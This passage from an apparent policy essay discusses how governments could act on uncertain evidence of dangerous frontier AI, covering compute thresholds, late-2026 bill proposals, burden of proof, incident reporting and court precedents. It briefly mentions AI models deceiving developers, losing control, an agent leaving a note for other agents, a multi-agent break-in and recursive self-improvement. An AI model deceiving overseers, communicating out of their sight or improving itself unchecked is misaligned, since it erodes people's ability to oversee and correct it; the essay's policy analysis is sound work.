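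China's emergency law is more relevant to early evidence. It divides emergency management into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and early warning, response, and rebuilding. In September 2025 the national standards committee, TC260, issued guidelines that apply these phases to generative AI, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity. The guidelines are not binding, and the levels describe how bad an incident is, not how sure anyone is that it will happen. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) includes principles for grading risks and warns that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself. Zhang and colleagues propose making companies' threshold policies compulsory and using them for the first two phases.

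### Counting operations

The EU and California both use training compute, the number of calculations needed to train a model, to decide which developers to cover. For a typical language model, that number is roughly six times the number of adjustable connections multiplied by the number of words or word fragments in the training data. Training a model with 500 billion connections on 10 trillion words or fragments therefore takes about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³, or 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, which is above the EU's threshold but below California's.

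A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and an auditor will get about the same answer. Compute is therefore a good trigger for duties that should apply without any evidence of danger. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) instead defines frontier AI by its capabilities, with no fixed compute threshold. Capabilities are closer to what matters, but if a law used this definition, a developer might not know until after training whether it applied.

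Compute thresholds can miss dangerous models, however. If training methods become three times as efficient every year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 10²⁵ in two years and less than 4 × 10²⁴ in three, which is below both thresholds. The law would stop covering new models with that ability just as smaller developers became able to train them. Specialised models can also be dangerous with much less training compute. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times lower than its general one.

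A count of training operations also doesn't capture what people do with the model afterwards. The break-in at Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents working together. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which a team of agents did 4.3 times as well as single-agent systems on a hacking test.

Compute is also a poor guide to which large models are dangerous. Nearly all frontier models exceed the threshold, so exceeding it is almost no evidence that a particular frontier model is dangerous. The AI Act sensibly treats compute as a starting point. A developer can argue that its large model is an exception, and the Commission can add a smaller model that is equally capable. A law that banned or restricted every model above a certain size would be much harder to justify.

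### The proposals of late 2026

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The bill would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic conceded was "not precise enough".

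The word "imminent" is a bigger problem than the court. A danger is imminent only when little time is left, so the government would have to wait until most of the lead time had passed. Claude Opus 4 would probably never have met this standard, since Anthropic itself had unresolved doubts about the model's biological abilities for months. The standard suits an emergency shutdown, but the law would also need lower standards for milder measures.

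By the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was proposing something broader, with legislation that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, measures to control the pace of frontier development, and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly build better AI systems. Assessments and audits need no prior evidence against a particular model, and a speed limit could also work without it because it restricts a kind of activity. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that federal law should primarily set a minimum standard, leaving states free to go further in most areas, and that complying with it should not protect companies from liability.

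Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) goes further, calling for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. It also proposes legislation to set up graduated powers in advance, starting with demands for more information, testing and safeguards and ending, if necessary, with limits on access to computing power or stronger public control. This is the closest of the proposals to a legal response ladder. Congress would still have to decide how much evidence each step requires, and most of the disagreement will be about that.

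OpenAI has called for shared safety checks before companies build more capable models. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports both stronger public institutions that can evaluate models before release and rules that governments tighten as capabilities grow. It leaves concrete proposals on pacing to a later paper. Shared thresholds would at least stop companies from choosing easier ones than their rivals, but they would not settle what to do when nobody can tell whether a model has crossed one.

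*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned document, proposes that federal agencies publish a scale of hazard levels within six months, with required safeguards for each. The proposal is modeled on the regulation of nuclear facilities and biosafety laboratories, but that comparison skips the hardest step, which is deciding which level an AI model belongs to. Inspectors can weigh nuclear material, and a laboratory normally knows which pathogen it is handling, but evaluators may disagree for a year about an AI model's level. The framework would need a rule for models that might belong to either of two levels. The simplest rule would be to apply the cheap safeguards of the higher level at once, and the expensive ones only if a better test shows that the model belongs there.

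Senate negotiators want to impose a duty of care on developers and let the government block models judged unsafe, though companies could challenge those decisions in federal court, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. By mid-September, no text had appeared and the negotiators had not settled how much power the government would hold. A House bill introduced after the Hugging Face break-in would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down systems it deems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Capability is a much lower bar than imminent risk, because many models may be capable of great harm in the wrong hands without being likely to cause it.

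| Proposal | What applies without evidence against a particular model | What it takes to restrict or stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's leaked bill | Outside evaluation | The government shows a court an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Amodei | Risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators | A speed limit would apply to the activity, not to one model |
| Microsoft | Government testing of the most advanced models | Graduated powers, with the standards still to be set |
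| OpenAI | Shared checks, public evaluations | Proposals on pacing still to come |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Embedded federal examiners | Safeguards depend on the hazard level; no stated test for a ban |
| Senate draft, as reported by Stan | Duty of care | The government judges the model unsafe; the company may sue |
| House bill, as reported by Law360 | Not the bill's focus | The department deems the system capable of catastrophic harm |

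### Who has to prove what

Anthropic's leaked bill would require the government to win in court before it could stop a model, while the Senate draft would let it block the model first and leave the company to sue. Given the same evidence, the model could therefore be blocked during the court case only under the Senate draft.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a case takes 60 days, and that during this time blocking a harmless model causes $200 million of losses, while leaving a dangerous one available causes $5 billion of harm on average. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, blocking it during the case is better when 5,000p > 200(1 − p), or when p is above about 4%. This threshold is far below the probability that should justify a permanent ban. It would be even lower if the company were about to publish the weights, because the harm could continue long after the 60 days.

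Another good reason to put some of the burden on developers is that they have most of the evidence. Newman and colleagues note that food and drug regulators don't let manufacturers be the only judges of their products' safety. But a drug company can run a trial on the people it wants to treat, whereas an AI developer has no equivalent safe way to test whether its model would help someone make a biological weapon. A law that required proof of safety before every release could have kept many frontier models off the market since 2025.

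It would be better to divide the burden of proof between developers and the government. Developers would have to run agreed tests, hand over the results and explain any doubts. If they refused, a court could assume that the missing evidence was unfavourable, so they would gain nothing by not testing. The cannot-rule-out standard could apply to filters, monitoring and other measures that a company can tolerate for a year. To impose a long ban, the government would have to persuade a judge that the risk was large enough to justify it.

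### Seeing what the companies see

Regulators can't respond to warning signs they don't hear about. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries using information up to August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. In a September letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition complained to the Senate that lawmakers had no meaningful insight into what frontier models can do, and asked for mandatory, independent audits.

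Existing reporting duties often begin too late. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it, undermines the developer's controls, and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The note that an OpenAI agent left for other agents in May 2026 would probably not have qualified.

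One workable rule would require a developer to tell the regulator within a few days of deciding that it can no longer rule out a dangerous capability. A duty to report every odd event would overwhelm the agency with paperwork. Anthropic reached that point of doubt in May 2025 and OpenAI in August 2026, and both disclosed it voluntarily. *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes a bill that would require reports of dangerous capabilities, but if that duty were written narrowly, a company could comply while staying silent until it was certain.

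Companies may also avoid forming doubts that they would have to report. The EU's code tries to reduce the fear of reporting by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Microsoft wants governments to separate compulsory reports of critical incidents from protected sharing of near misses and warning signals. American aviation has had a similar arrangement since the 1970s, in which pilots report safety problems to NASA instead of their regulator. The regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if pilots report promptly. AI companies are few and easy to recognise, so anonymity would protect them less than it protects pilots. They would therefore need a legal guarantee about how officials could use the reports.

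Examiners working inside companies could see warning signs before anyone decides to report them. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes full access for federal teams, and Amodei says Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with embedded evaluators. Examiners would also need a duty to act, because access alone was not enough for the supervisors of Signature Bank. They would also need somewhere to send a concern that looks minor at one company but appears at several others in the same month.

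*Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026), by a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, proposes a federal AI risks council. Technical leaders from AI companies and senior intelligence and security officials would meet each week to review incidents, near misses and new capabilities. The council would write up the most plausible dangerous scenarios, the evidence for and against each, and steps to reduce the risks. One senior White House official would have to decide what to do next, and could order more government testing or convene an emergency response.

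The weekly council is a good answer to the complaint that "watch more closely" is an empty instruction, because someone has to make a decision every week. The former official thinks it would need no new law. That is true of the meetings, but without a law the council would depend on companies volunteering bad news and agreeing to hand over unreleased models for testing. Each week, the council would start by asking what the most dangerous plausible story is. This will produce many false alarms, so the council should record its forecasts and check how they turned out.

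Governments also need to share warning signs with each other. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to establish an incident-reporting hotline with China, which could help if both countries' models pose the same danger.

### Acting on doubt and surviving in court

American courts have let agencies act on uncertain evidence when the law allowed it. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), a federal appeals court upheld limits on lead in petrol although nobody had proved that exhaust fumes were harming the public. The law covered fuel additives that "will endanger" public health, and the court held that danger is less than actual harm. It added that a "lesser risk of a greater harm" can endanger people as much as a greater risk of a lesser harm, a principle close to the cost-loss rule.

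Four years later, in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the Supreme Court struck down a stricter limit on workers' exposure to benzene because the Occupational Safety and Health Administration had not first established that the existing limit left workers at significant risk. The leading opinion required the agency to show that a significant risk was more likely than not, but did not require proof of harm. It suggested that a one-in-a-thousand chance of death could be significant.

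That standard contains two probabilities, and an AI law could use the same structure. The model in the earlier example had a 14% chance of being dangerous. A regulator would lose if it could limit access only when a model was more likely than not to be dangerous. It could win if it had to show only that there was probably a substantial risk, and the law defined "substantial" as at least one in ten. Company lawyers would dispute the 14%, so the law or its detailed rules should also name observable triggers, such as the model passing a particular test and the developer failing to offer a better test. A judge can check whether those things happened without having to decide which forecasters are right.

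Congress would have to write this standard clearly. After *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, so an agency that stretches an old statute to cover AI runs a considerable risk of losing in court.

Congress could also require too much analysis. In 1989 the Environmental Protection Agency banned most uses of asbestos after ten years of work and more than 100 studies. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), an appeals court threw out most of the ban, partly because the law called for the "least burdensome" adequate measure and the agency had not properly considered milder ones. A response ladder would help an AI regulator meet such a requirement, since the regulator would already have compared the lower steps. But the law shouldn't force the regulator to try each step in turn, because there may not be time.

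In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the EU's General Court, then called the Court of First Instance, upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed while scientists still disagreed about whether this use increased antibiotic resistance in people. The court also held that a purely hypothetical risk would not have justified the ban. A regulator could probably defend limiting access to an AI model based on a flawed but relevant test, but would have much more trouble defending a ban based only on a hypothetical scenario.

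The June order against Anthropic avoided most of this scrutiny. Congress has exempted most decisions under the export control law from ordinary court review, so the Commerce Department could act without preparing to defend its evidence before a judge. That makes export controls tempting in an emergency, but it also means officials can restrict a model for bad reasons and never have to explain why. And because the controls are meant to keep technology from foreigners, they leave out misuse by Americans.

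An emergency order written for AI could be nearly as fast and much easier to check. It would take effect immediately and last perhaps 30 days, with written reasons and a hearing within the first week. A judge could read sensitive test results in private. To extend the order, the agency would have to report what it had learned since issuing it, so it would need to start a better test on the first day.
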